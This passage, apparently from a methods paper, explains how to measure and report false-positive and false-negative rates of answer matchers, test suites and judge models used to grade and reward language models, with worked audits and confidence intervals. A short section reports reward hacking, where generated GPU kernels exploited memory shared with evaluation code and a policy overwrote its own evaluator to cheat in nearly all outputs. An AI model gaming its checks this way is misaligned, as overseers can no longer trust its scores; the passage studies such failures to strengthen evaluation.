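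Scores also depend on how a verifier extracts answers and on its settings. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used to read each mathematics answer from a fixed closing sentence. A model got no credit if it instead put the answer in a box written in LaTeX, the standard markup for mathematics. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company replaced this grader and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, those of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, and the top 20 changed substantially. Hugging Face gave many examples of correct answers that the old grader had rejected, but no false-positive rate for the new one, so some of the rise may come from wrong answers that the new grader accepted.

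The check itself can fail even when the answer key is sound and the right text has been extracted, for example when unit tests are weak or a judge model is lenient. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a rule-based matcher that treated −4ni and −4in as different because the two answers listed the symbols in a different order and typeset the i differently.

Finally, a model may be able to alter the check. Sakana AI's kernels exploited memory that the evaluation code also used. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the policy could overwrite its evaluator. By the end, the policy cheated in 99.9% of its outputs and solved only 1.2% of problems on the first attempt. A paper has to list the files, memory and network connections that the model's output can reach while the verifier runs, so that readers can judge this risk.

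### The same answers under four configurations

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how much the choice of answer matcher and its settings matters. Such audits usually need someone to decide which answers are correct, but Xin avoided this by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning \frac{1}{2} into \dfrac{1}{2}, which is the same fraction in larger type. Rejecting such a rewrite is a provable false negative. Other rewrites changed the meaning, for example by adding one to a number, and accepting one of those is a provable false positive.

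The audit used 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic and the rest came from GSM8K, MATH and a larger collection called Big-Math. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite in 14 categories and collected 307,420 verdicts from four configurations:

- Math-Verify, set to extract LaTeX
- Math-Verify, set to extract only plain expressions
- a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math line of models, which tidies both answers and compares the text
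- a cascade that tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra

A verifier that never claimed to handle set notation is not defective for rejecting it, so Xin scored each configuration only on the categories it claims to handle. On that basis, acceptance of equivalent answers ran from 53.8% to 95.2%. Xin describes the inputs as identical, but the exclusions mean that the four rates cover different numbers of pairs. The excluded rejections are in Xin's appendix, so one can put all four configurations on the same 31,266 pairs, as in the last column:

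| Configuration | Pairs it claims to handle | Accepted | Verdict rate | Accepted, all 31,266 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | about 87% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | about 42% |

The spread is slightly wider on the common set, but the string normaliser no longer ranks first. Without the synthetic answers, acceptance on the categories each configuration is described as handling ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade is just ahead of the normaliser. The evidence that configurations differ greatly is therefore stronger than the evidence about which is best.

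The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 pairs. The acceptance rates imply that the plain setting accepted more than a quarter of the pairs that the LaTeX setting rejected, so neither is simply the stricter one. Readers therefore can't tell from "We graded with Math-Verify" how answers were graded. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* uses another combination, with LaTeX extraction for the reference and both kinds of extraction for the model's output.

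Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX setting's failures and 74.1% of the plain setting's. Both settings accepted \frac{1}{2} but rejected it when a full stop or a line break followed it. These shares partly reflect how Xin built the test, because whitespace and punctuation rewrites made up half of all the pairs. The LaTeX setting rejected rewritten sets about as often (37.5%) as it rejected whitespace and punctuation rewrites (37.2%). How much a stray full stop affects results in practice depends on how often models write one, so measuring the effect requires estimating error rates on real outputs.

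The audit also found a false positive that begins at an exact threshold. The cascade treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. That margin reaches one when the reference answer is 10,000, so the cascade accepts 10,001 in its place. It rejected every off-by-one answer below that threshold and accepted every one from there upward, while the other three configurations rejected them all. The cascade accepted 16.0% of the 1,287 off-by-one answers, but that average would mislead almost any user, because the fault would never appear on a benchmark whose answers are all small whole numbers and could appear often on one about populations or prices. Reporting the tolerance is therefore more informative than reporting the average.

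Xin tested only rewrites chosen in advance. Fuzzing, an automated search for inputs that a verifier mishandles, can find errors that nobody thought to test for.

### Counting missing verdicts

The cascade accepted 87.3% of the equivalent answers and rejected none. On the rest, it crashed, timed out or failed to parse the answer. The string normaliser always returned a verdict, so all its failures were rejections. Readers can't tell from a single acceptance rate that the cascade needs a better parser and the normaliser needs a better comparison.

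The cascade's verdict rate was zero on sets and on unreduced fractions such as 12/36, so Xin entered its error rate as "not applicable". Counting each crash on a set as a rejection would give a false-positive rate of 0% on wrong sets, which would look perfect, and a false-negative rate of 100% on correct ones, even though the cascade had judged none of them.

Missing verdicts also affect a model's score. If a verifier judges 900 of 1,000 outputs and accepts 540, the score is 60% of judged outputs or 54% of all outputs. Either is legitimate if the paper states which one it reports. In training, the software must assign some reward when no verdict arrives, and a reward of zero penalises the policy as a wrong answer would.

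The outcome in some of these cases depends on the time limit, and defaults vary. The documentation page *math rubric* gives a limit of five seconds for one tool built on Math-Verify, while CAMEL-AI gives 30 seconds for another. A correct answer that takes ten seconds to compare could get a verdict from the second tool but not the first. The configured limit also may not apply to every check. In the training library verl, it works only in a program's main thread, and checks in other threads have no time limit.

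### What to state

For each role, a paper should give the verifier's name and version. Math-Verify 0.9.0 was released on 10 January 2026, according to PyPI's *recent updates for math-verify*, so it cannot be the version used to regrade the leaderboard in February 2025. The paper should also give the versions of supporting software. Xin fixed the version of ANTLR4, the parsing software, because behaviour differs between versions. PyTorch's reward code for MATH compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and as plain text if it is not, so the same script can run different verifiers on different machines.

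A paper should next report the extraction settings, numerical tolerance, time limit and treatment of missing verdicts. For a judge model, it should report the exact model, prompt, sampling settings and scoring scale. The scale can matter a good deal in best-of-n. When Rawal and colleagues had a model score images from 1 to 10, more than 80% of prompts ended in a tie for the top score, and the choice among the tied images was effectively random. A paper that selects outputs by score should also state how it breaks ties.

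The verdict rate belongs beside these settings, and the final grader needs its own entry even if it is the same program as the reward verifier. The false-positive and false-negative rates require a separate measurement. For an imaginary study that trains a model on mathematics problems, the line might read:

> We used no data filter. Math-Verify 0.9.0, with ANTLR4 runtime 4.13.2, computed the reward. It extracted LaTeX from references and both LaTeX and plain expressions from outputs, rounded decimals to 6 places, and had a 5-second limit. It returned a verdict on 98.7% of 512,000 training outputs, and the rest received a reward of 0. We drew one sample per problem, so there was no selection step. The final grader was GPT-OSS-120B at temperature 0, which used the prompt in Appendix B and answered "equivalent" or "not equivalent". It returned a verdict on 99.9% of 4,000 test outputs, and we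 counted the rest as wrong.

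## Measuring false-positive and false-negative rates

Researchers can read a verifier's acceptance rate and verdict rate from their logs. To estimate its false-positive and false-negative rates, they also need to compare its verdicts with a reference standard. They can do this on two random samples, one of accepted outputs and one of rejected outputs, instead of checking every output.

### The two-sample audit

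Suppose a verifier accepts 2,000 outputs and rejects 8,000. An auditor checks 200 randomly chosen outputs from each group against the reference standard and finds that 30 of the accepted outputs are wrong and 6 of the rejected outputs are correct. If people do the checking, they should not see the verifier's verdicts, which could influence their judgments.

The auditor then scales each result up to the group it came from. If 15% of the accepted sample is wrong, about 300 of the 2,000 accepted outputs are wrong. If 3% of the rejected sample is correct, about 240 of the 8,000 rejected outputs are correct. These two estimates fill in the whole table:

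| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 1,700 | 240 | 1,940 |
| Incorrect output | 300 | 7,760 | 8,060 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The FPR is 300/8,060, or 3.7%, the FNR is 240/1,940, or 12.4%, and precision is 85%.

Without the scaling step, the estimated error rates are very different. In the raw audit counts, the verifier accepted 30 of 224 incorrect outputs (13.4%) and rejected 6 of 176 correct ones (3.4%), which makes false positives look like the bigger problem. These counts are misleading because rejected outputs make up half of the audited sample but four fifths of all outputs. A single random sample of 400 outputs would need no scaling, but it would include only about 80 accepted outputs, or about 8 if the verifier accepted 2% of outputs.

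Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) published an audit of this kind in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They trained a small model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements and checked each proposed counterexample with a Python program specific to that statement. They first tried to validate the programs with hand-written tests but gave up because judging the code was slow and subjective. Instead, one of the researchers judged 177 of the model's counterexamples by hand, confirming 99 of the 101 that the programs had accepted and finding 74 of the 76 rejected ones invalid.

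They report a false-accept rate of 2.0%, which is one minus precision. Calculating the FPR and FNR also requires the acceptance rate. On the test set, the programs accepted 35% of the model's answers after the first stage of training and 50% after the second. If the error shares the audit found among accepted and rejected answers held at both stages, the FPR was 1.1% and the FNR 4.7% at the first stage, compared with 2.0% and 2.6% at the second. Anyone who publishes an audit should therefore report how many outputs the verifier accepted and rejected overall, and how many of each the auditor checked.

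### How precise the rates are

With 200 checks per group, luck matters. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how much. For an observed share p in a sample of n, its 95% limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The more familiar interval, p ± 1.96 standard errors, works badly for rare events and has zero width when the auditor finds no errors. In the worked example, the Wilson interval runs from 10.7% to 20.6% for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and from 1.4% to 6.4% for the share of rejected outputs that are correct.

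Because the second interval applies to 8,000 outputs, even its narrow range means the verifier could have rejected anywhere from about 111 to about 511 correct outputs. With 1,700 correct outputs accepted, the FNR could be anywhere from 111/1,811 to 511/2,211, or about 6% to 23%. The FPR is less uncertain, ranging only from 2.7% to 5.0% as the number of wrong acceptances varies over its own interval.

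The auditor should therefore spend any extra effort on rejected outputs. If the auditor checked 800 of them and 3% were again correct, the range for the FNR would shrink to about 9–17%. These ranges come from varying one share while holding the other fixed. To let both vary, the auditor can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws both samples from the audited outputs and recalculates the rates.

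An audit that finds no errors only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the true share of errors is p, the chance that n checks all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so zero errors in 200 checks rules out a share above about 1.5% at the 95% level. If the auditor had found no correct output among the 200 rejected ones, up to 120 of the 8,000 rejections could still be mistakes, and the FNR could be as high as 6.6%.

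The 3/n rule applies only to a random sample of the outputs in question. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports errors as counts over cases known to be wrong, which is good practice because readers can calculate their own bounds. After a series of repairs, its mathematics verifier accepted 0 of 120 wrong cases. If these were a random sample of a model's wrong answers, the upper bound on the FPR would be 2.5%. But the researchers constructed the cases and used them to measure the effect of each repair, so the zero mainly shows that the repairs removed the faults these cases were built to expose.

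The rule and the interval also assume that errors are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on eight outputs for the same prompt, although part of it may come from differences in difficulty between prompts. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measures the effect of this correlation with the design effect, a quantity from survey research. For groups of k outputs with correlation r, the design effect is 1 + (k − 1)r, and dividing the sample size by it gives the effective sample size. With k = 8 and r = 0.53, the design effect is 4.7, so 200 outputs drawn in groups of eight have an effective sample size of about 42. Finding zero errors would then rule out only error rates above about 7%. Auditing one output per problem is the simplest way to avoid this loss.

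A Wilson interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so it doesn't suit auditors who want to keep checking until the interval is narrow enough. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid even if the auditor recalculates them after every check.

### Reference standards and how they fail

None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in the reference standard. They matter most when the verifier's errors are rare. In the worked example, a reference standard that wrongly approved 3% of incorrect outputs would label about six of the 200 rejected outputs correct even if the verifier was right to reject them all, so the estimated FNR of 12.4% could be due entirely to mistakes in the reference standard. An auditor should confirm each apparent error by a second method, which takes little time when there are only six.

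Stricter tests can check thousands of programs with little effort, but they may reject correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) generated extra tests for a random sample of 300 programming problems, and the mean false-positive rate fell from 8.27% to 2.11%. However, on 134 of the 257 problems that received new tests, the tests also lowered the pass rate of solutions believed to be correct. The paper suggests using the pattern of failures to judge whether the solutions or the tests are at fault. If several different tests reject the same family of solutions, those solutions probably have a real fault, but if a single new test rejects many known-good solutions, the test is more likely to be ambiguous, too slow or outside the specification. Zhang read the programs that had passed the original MBPP tests but failed newer ones, and found that only about half were wrong.

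**Execution against a known fix** compares how a patch and a trusted solution behave on the same inputs. Anyone can rerun the comparison, but a difference is not always an error, since the instructions may allow several behaviours. The trusted solution may also be wrong. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) logged 28 defects in the verifiers of their own software benchmark, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. For some tasks, the answer key was the output of a reference program they had written. That program passed perfectly when they ran it through the verifier as a check, because they were comparing its output with itself.

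One of these reference programs, which simulated an industrial controller, used a timing convention that contradicted an example in the task's own specification. The researchers noticed only when three models produced identical logs that disagreed with the reference. Agreement among models is a reason to investigate a reference answer, but it does not prove the answer wrong. In another case, four models agreed on a different figure and the reference was right.

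An auditor can also use **deliberately damaged solutions**, taking a correct solution, breaking it, and checking whether the verifier still accepts it. Because the auditor knows the right verdict in advance, the share accepted estimates the FPR for that kind of damage without any scaling. The auditor can measure the FNR in the same way by making harmless changes to a correct solution, like the rewrites Xin used for answer matchers.

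Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, used this method to audit the official verifiers of several benchmarks. For DeepSWE, they removed one hunk (a contiguous block of edits) at a time from each known fix. On 36 of 106 tasks (34%), at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks. This percentage is not an FPR, because the tests may have caught most of the incomplete patches on each of those tasks. When they removed single lines instead, patches on 50 tasks kept full marks, but on at least 18 of these the missing line was only a comment or documentation, so they reported only the figure for hunks. Some hunks may also be harmless to remove, so 36 could be slightly too high.

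Their results on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, show how much harmless damage can inflate a measured FPR. They made 133 damaged versions of the reference solutions by cutting scripts short or corrupting output files, and the official tests accepted 44. Of those 44, 15 were identical in effect to the undamaged solution, and a review by hand found that another 19 still met every requirement, so only 10 were wrong. Counting every damaged version as wrong gives an FPR of 33%. Counting only those 10 and the 89 rejected versions, if all 89 were wrong, gives 10 of 99, or about 10%. On a similar set of science tasks, the same correction lowers the rate from 32% to 5%.

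The method therefore includes checking the labels. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), human reviewers judged 200 constructed cases, half meant to be valid and half invalid, without seeing the intended labels. They upheld 98% of the labels. Measured against the reviewers' judgments, the verifier made two false acceptances and two false rejections, a rate of about 2% for each. Even with accurate labels, artificial faults may be easier to catch than the mistakes models make.

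**Human review** can find errors in what the other methods assume is correct. Zouak and colleagues' reviewer overturned two rejections, one of which involved a true statement mislabeled as false. The model had correctly answered that no counterexample existed, but the program rejected this answer because of the label. Testing against that label would not have revealed the error. But human review is expensive and inconsistent. One person made all 177 judgments, so the study can't show how often a second qualified reviewer would have disagreed.

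Judge models are cheaper than human reviewers, but their verdicts can be inconsistent. MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, grades answers using a judge model that compares them with a list of factual claims. Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran this judge twice on identical inputs for 500 tasks, with its randomness setting at zero, and its verdicts differed on 72. One verdict in each differing pair must be wrong, so at least 72 of the 1,000 verdicts, or 7.2%, were errors. The judge's instructions also allowed numerical differences of up to 5%, but it rejected answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted answers that were 6% off on 40.

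Adding judges may help less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses judges more carefully. The researchers generated four responses to each problem in Big-Math and kept about 226,000 that a rule-based matcher had rejected even though they gave an answer in the required format. Two models from different developers regraded these responses, and the researchers counted a false negative only if both models called the response correct. Both did so for 87,000 responses, or 38.5%. A manual check of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake. The researchers did not hand-check responses that either model had called wrong. Some of those may have been correct, so the true share may be higher than 38.5%.

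The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, so it is not the matcher's FNR. The collection has about 250,000 problems, and so about a million responses, of which the matcher can have accepted at most about 774,000. If all of those were correct, the FNR would be 87,000 out of 861,000, or about 10%. It would be higher if some accepted responses were wrong or if some responses had no answer in the required format. The matcher may well have rejected a tenth of the correct answers, but these figures are not evidence that it rejected 38.5% of them.

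An auditor can run some simple checks on any reference standard before using it. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected existing verifiers for 267 tasks to serve as reference standards and tested each on solutions they had constructed to be right or wrong. They reran each verifier on the same solution to see whether its verdict changed. They also removed one check from each verifier and confirmed that at least one test case exposed the change. They made sure the test cases could distinguish the verifier from a trivial one that accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts only the reference solution. They excluded 45 tasks with confirmed defects, including 35 whose verifiers counted skipped tests as passes. They point out that a verifier and a constructed label can agree and both be wrong.

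### A full audit: SWE-Gym-Verified

The most thorough of these audits, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), combines several reference standards to examine SWE-Gym, a collection of SWE-bench-style tasks used to train coding agents.

To find tests that reject correct patches, two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every check in the tests that a fix has to make pass. They flagged checks that seemed to require something neither the problem report nor the existing code specifies. A flag counted as an error only if a model also wrote an alternative fix that followed the report, ran the tests on it and showed that they rejected it. Of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, 1,091 (55%) had at least one such test. As with DeepSWE, this is a share of tasks, so it doesn't give the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

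To measure false positives, the researchers collected 1,854 different patches that had passed the tests. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models called it wrong and a script confirmed it. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the known fix but a different output on the patch, which shows that the patch broke something that used to work. By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were wrong. The researchers could not classify another 37.3%. The rule misses patches that fix only part of the problem, because the original code and the known fix behave differently on the part left unfixed.

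Requiring a script substantially reduced the number of patches counted as wrong. Without that requirement, Claude labeled 705 patches wrong and GPT labeled 1,088 wrong. Both labeled 656 of the same patches wrong, and a script confirmed 484 of those. An FPR based on a single judge model would have depended heavily on the choice of model.

Two of the researchers then judged 105 items by hand, without AI assistance and without knowing the audit's verdicts:

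| Items | Number | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged checks | 45 | Both agreed that 33 required something unspecified |
| Checks from tasks the audit had kept | 30 | One objected to 3, the other to 1 |
| Patches counted as false positives | 15 | One called 10 wrong, the other 12 |
| Patches counted as correct | 15 | Each called 1 wrong |

The reviewers rarely disagreed with each other, but they disputed a noticeable share of the errors the models reported. This suggests that the 55% is somewhat too high, although the reviewers saw only one check per task and others may have been faulty. Even the 26.1%, which the researchers describe as conservative, may include some correct patches.

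To look for errors the audit had missed, the researchers also ran the full procedure on 79 randomly chosen tasks that it had cleared, and found a faulty test in two. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of cleared tasks with a faulty test is 0.7–8.8%. This sample estimates the audit's misses in the same way that the rejected-output sample in a two-sample audit estimates a verifier's false negatives.

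The repairs provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's judgment. For some faulty tasks, the researchers added the missing requirement to the problem report. On 154 such tasks, a small model passed an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts than it had before the repair. Its average did not change on 92 unrepaired tasks that they measured again. The model could evidently solve many of the repaired tasks once the reports stated what the tests required.

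### Cost, and tasks without a reference standard

Measuring a verifier's error rates need not be expensive. The SWE-Gym-Verified audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use, or about $2,900 for all 2,265 tasks, excluding part of the GPT models' work. A random sample of 200 tasks would have cost at least $260. By comparison, each training run in the main experiment used eight GPUs for a total of 168 to 401 GPU-hours. The initial ratings, made before any code was run, matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks for Claude and 95% for GPT, so a cheaper audit would have given similar verdicts about which tasks had faulty tests.

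Human time is often the larger expense. At five minutes per output, the 400 checks in the worked example would take about 33 hours, and outputs for hard software tasks can take much longer to check. The objection is therefore strong against auditing every output of every verifier, but weaker against auditing a sample. Even 50 checks are informative, because if 50 randomly chosen accepted outputs are all correct, the verifier's precision is probably at least 94%.

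Error rates are harder to measure on tasks with no reference standard, where nobody can tell reliably whether an output is correct. Running a judge twice on the same input can still reveal some errors, because if the verdict changes, one of the two must be wrong. A verifier also makes an error if it accepts an answer but rejects a rewording with the same meaning. These checks give only a lower bound on the error rate, because they miss cases where the verifier is consistently wrong.

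More often, the auditor can settle most cases but not all. Leaving out the unsettled cases can bias the result, because they are likely to be the hard ones. *KernelAudit* (2026), an audit of checks for model-written GPU kernels, instead calculates the result twice, once counting every unsettled output as correct and once counting them all as wrong. If the auditor in the worked example had found 30 wrong outputs among the 200 accepted ones and could not decide on another 20, the share wrong would be between 15% and 25%. For SWE-Gym, the same method puts the share of passing patches that are wrong between 26.1% and 63.4%, if the verdicts on the settled patches are right. A report should give both ends of the range and the number of unsettled cases.

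Auditing only the accepted or only the rejected outputs also gives a lower bound on one error rate. If the auditor checks only accepted outputs and estimates that 300 are wrong, the FPR is at least 300/8,300, or 3.6%, since no more than 8,000 rejected outputs can be incorrect. The FNR could be anything from zero to 82%, so the report should call it unmeasured. If the auditor checks only rejected outputs and estimates that 240 are correct, the FNR is at least 240/2,240, or 10.7%, since no more than 2,000 accepted outputs can be correct. In both cases the report should say which group the auditor did not check. These figures apply only to the set of outputs from which the auditor drew the sample.

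## Stating which outputs the rates were measured on

An FPR is an average over the wrong outputs it was measured on, and a verifier accepts some kinds of wrong output more often than others. Suppose a judge model accepts 1% of answers that contradict themselves and 30% of answers with one subtle error. If 90% of a model's wrong answers contradict themselves and the rest have one subtle error, the judge's FPR on that model is about 4%. If the split for another model is 40% and 60%, the same judge's FPR is about 18%. The FNR is an average over correct outputs and varies in the same way.

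*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) presents a mathematical theory in which each wrong output has its own probability of being accepted. One practical conclusion is that auditors have to measure the false positive rate (FPR) on errors made by the model under study, because invented errors or errors from another model can have a different mix of acceptance probabilities.

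### Hard problems at a fixed false-positive rate

Because precision depends on accuracy as well as on the verifier, it can collapse on hard problems even if the FPR never changes. For a model with accuracy a and a verifier with no false negatives, the acceptance rate is a + (1 − a) × FPR. The second term counts the wrong outputs, so the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is:

(1 − a) × FPR / (a + (1 − a) × FPR)

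With the FPR fixed at 2%, 10,000 outputs give:

| Accuracy | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 5% | 500 | 190 | 28% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 199 | 80% |

The number of false positives only doubles from the top row to the bottom, but the number of correct outputs falls by a factor of 100. As a rule of thumb, about half of the accepted outputs are wrong when the accuracy is as low as the FPR. False negatives raise that share by removing correct outputs from the accepted group.

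An error rate averaged over a benchmark can hide the problem. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half the problems and 0.5% of the time on the other half. If an auditor pools all the outputs, only 2% of the accepted outputs are wrong, because nearly all accepted outputs come from the easy half. But a system that resamples until acceptance submits one output per problem, so half of its submissions are for hard problems. With the same model, problems and verifier, about 40% of all its submissions are wrong.

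Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, use the same formula to study training data collected by sampling until an answer passes. If a problem's first accepted answer comes on attempt N, its observed acceptance rate is 1/N. Allowing for false positives, the best estimate of the model's accuracy on that problem is (1/N − FPR) / (1 − FPR), or zero if that is negative. At an FPR of 2%, about 2% of the answers first accepted on the second attempt are wrong, compared with 14% on the eighth and 31% on the sixteenth. From the fiftieth attempt on, the estimated share of wrong answers is 100%, which is too pessimistic because it relies on a single best guess at the accuracy. But Rao and colleagues also prove that the expected share rises with N when they average over all possible accuracies.

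They tested the prediction by drawing up to eight answers per problem from Qwen3-8B and grading them with an answer matcher. They sorted the problems by when the first answer passed, leaving out those whose first two answers both passed. Three mathematics PhDs then reviewed 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from, and two judge models each reviewed 1,000 per group. The table gives the share of accepted answers that each reviewer called wrong:

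| First acceptance | Mathematicians | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 attempts | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| On attempt 3 or 4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| On attempts 5 to 8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The mathematicians' first and last figures have 95% intervals of about 20–37% and 39–59%, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The middle figure is compatible with either of the other two. All three figures are shares of accepted answers, and accuracy fell from group to group, so a constant FPR could produce the whole trend. The experiment is good evidence that precision falls on hard problems, but it doesn't establish whether the FPR changed.

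How high the figures are depends heavily on the reference standard. The judge models were told to count a correct final answer as wrong if the reasoning does not support it. The mathematicians presumably applied a similar rule, since answer matchers rarely accept a wrong final answer. Even so, the mathematicians called two to four times as many answers wrong as the judge models did.

### Stronger models and harder problems

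The FPR can also vary widely with the model that wrote the answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions without an answer key. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Differences in the problems can't explain this gap, because the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong answer per problem from each model.

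Their explanation is that weak models make more obvious mistakes. They had another model search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. It found fewer of these in the answers of stronger models, whose wrong answers tended to follow consistently from an early mistake.

This is consistent with the finding that weaker models had more false positives among their accepted HumanEval programs, because precision rises with accuracy and falls as the FPR rises. Suppose the weak model is right 30% of the time and the strong one 80%, and the judge accepts every correct answer. With FPRs of 32% and 83%, about 43% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 17% of the strong model's. A reader who applied the weak model's FPR to the strong model would expect only 7% of its accepted answers to be wrong.

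How much a verifier helps also depends on which model's outputs it filters. On a set of 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to discard answers it judged wrong, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

Problem difficulty had its clearest effect on false negatives. Zhou and colleagues ranked problems by how often the 15 models solved them and examined GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct answers at each of four difficulty levels. Gupta and Joshi give the FNR as 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. They attribute these figures and the fall from 68% to 17% to the same verifier, although the fall was measured on Qwen2.5-72B. Such mistakes are easy to make when people cite rates without saying how they were measured.

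An FNR of 49% matters most when the model's accuracy is low. If a model is right 5% of the time and the verifier's FPR is 2%, an FNR of 49% instead of zero increases the share of accepted outputs that are wrong from 28% to 43%.

The judges often rejected correct answers because they had solved the problem themselves and got it wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false negatives contained a mistake in its own solution. Such mistakes also make the FPR depend on the question format. If a judge's own solution to a multiple-choice question is wrong, it rejects the correct answer and accepts any answer that matches its own. When wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options, the judge accepts half of them if the question has three options, but only one in nine if it has ten.

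Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the ordinary models caught, but two reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before answering, caught more on easier problems. So an auditor can't assume that difficulty affects every verifier in the same way. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combine the scores of many judges and reward models. They deal with this variation by grouping questions by their ratio of correct to incorrect answers and estimating the verifiers' accuracy separately in each group.

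Verifiers that have an answer key show a different pattern. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labeled whether each answer agreed with the key, and its labels closely matched human judgments on 1,000 examples. Math-Verify rejected an average of 8% of the correct answers from two strong reasoning models, a higher rate than for weaker models. The FNR of rule-based matchers reached 22% on Skywork-OR1, one of the more difficult sets. Huang and colleagues attribute the higher rate for strong models to hard questions that only those models can solve and that rule-based matchers misjudge. If so, a stronger model raises the FNR partly because its correct outputs include answers to harder problems.

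The matchers' precision stayed above 99% on answers from the stronger of the two reasoning models, but that figure doesn't apply to other models either. Suppose the model was right 80% of the time and the matcher had no false negatives. A precision of 99% would then mean an FPR of 4%. If the same FPR held for a model that was right 5% of the time, 43% of its accepted answers would be wrong.

The policy's outputs change during training, so the verifier's error rates may drift. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published rates come from fixed sets of outputs, and they ask authors to measure the rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They describe the drift as a hypothesis for verifiers with an answer key, because their main evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who used no answer key and trained no policy.

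### Constructed and real outputs

An error rate measured on constructed outputs, such as the rewritten reference answers in Xin's audit, depends on which variants the auditor included. Xin describes the FNR on these rewrites as a lower bound on the FNR for real outputs, because real answers also fail in ways the rewrites do not cover. That would hold only if models wrote the awkward variants at least as often as the test set contains them. If models seldom write them, the constructed rate can exceed the real one. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting rejected 20% of Xin's rewrites, more than twice the 8% that Huang and colleagues measured on strong models' real answers, though the two studies may have used different versions and settings.

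Constructed wrong answers, by contrast, may be easier to catch than real mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an FPR of only 2.0% for a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, on artificially corrupted answers. This is good evidence that the model detects that kind of corruption, but weak evidence about its FPR on a policy's own mistakes. The same mistake can also be harder for a model to catch when the model made it. Han cites a study of 14 open models in which, on average, 64.5% of the models' own errors remained after self-checking, although the models caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

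Constructed outputs are best for showing that a fault exists, locating it exactly, and comparing verifiers on identical inputs. They also help a developer confirm that a repair worked. To correct a reported score or estimate precision, an auditor needs error rates measured on a random sample of the outputs used to compute that score.

Auditors can combine the two kinds of evidence by counting how often each constructed variant occurs in real outputs. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites. If 3% of a model's correct answers differed from the key in these ways, these rejections would add about 1.1 percentage points to the FNR, or about 11 points if 30% did. This works only if the real variants resemble the constructed ones.

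### Outputs that a search has already selected

Searching for outputs that a verifier accepts also turns up wrong ones. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers in a training set's key with "0" and let Llama-3.1-8B sample answers. The model found an output that matched a false "0" in 4.3% of cases with two samples per problem and in 28.1% with 16. Independent draws, each with a 2.2% chance of a match, would give about 4% and 30%, so a constant rate per output is enough to explain the increase.

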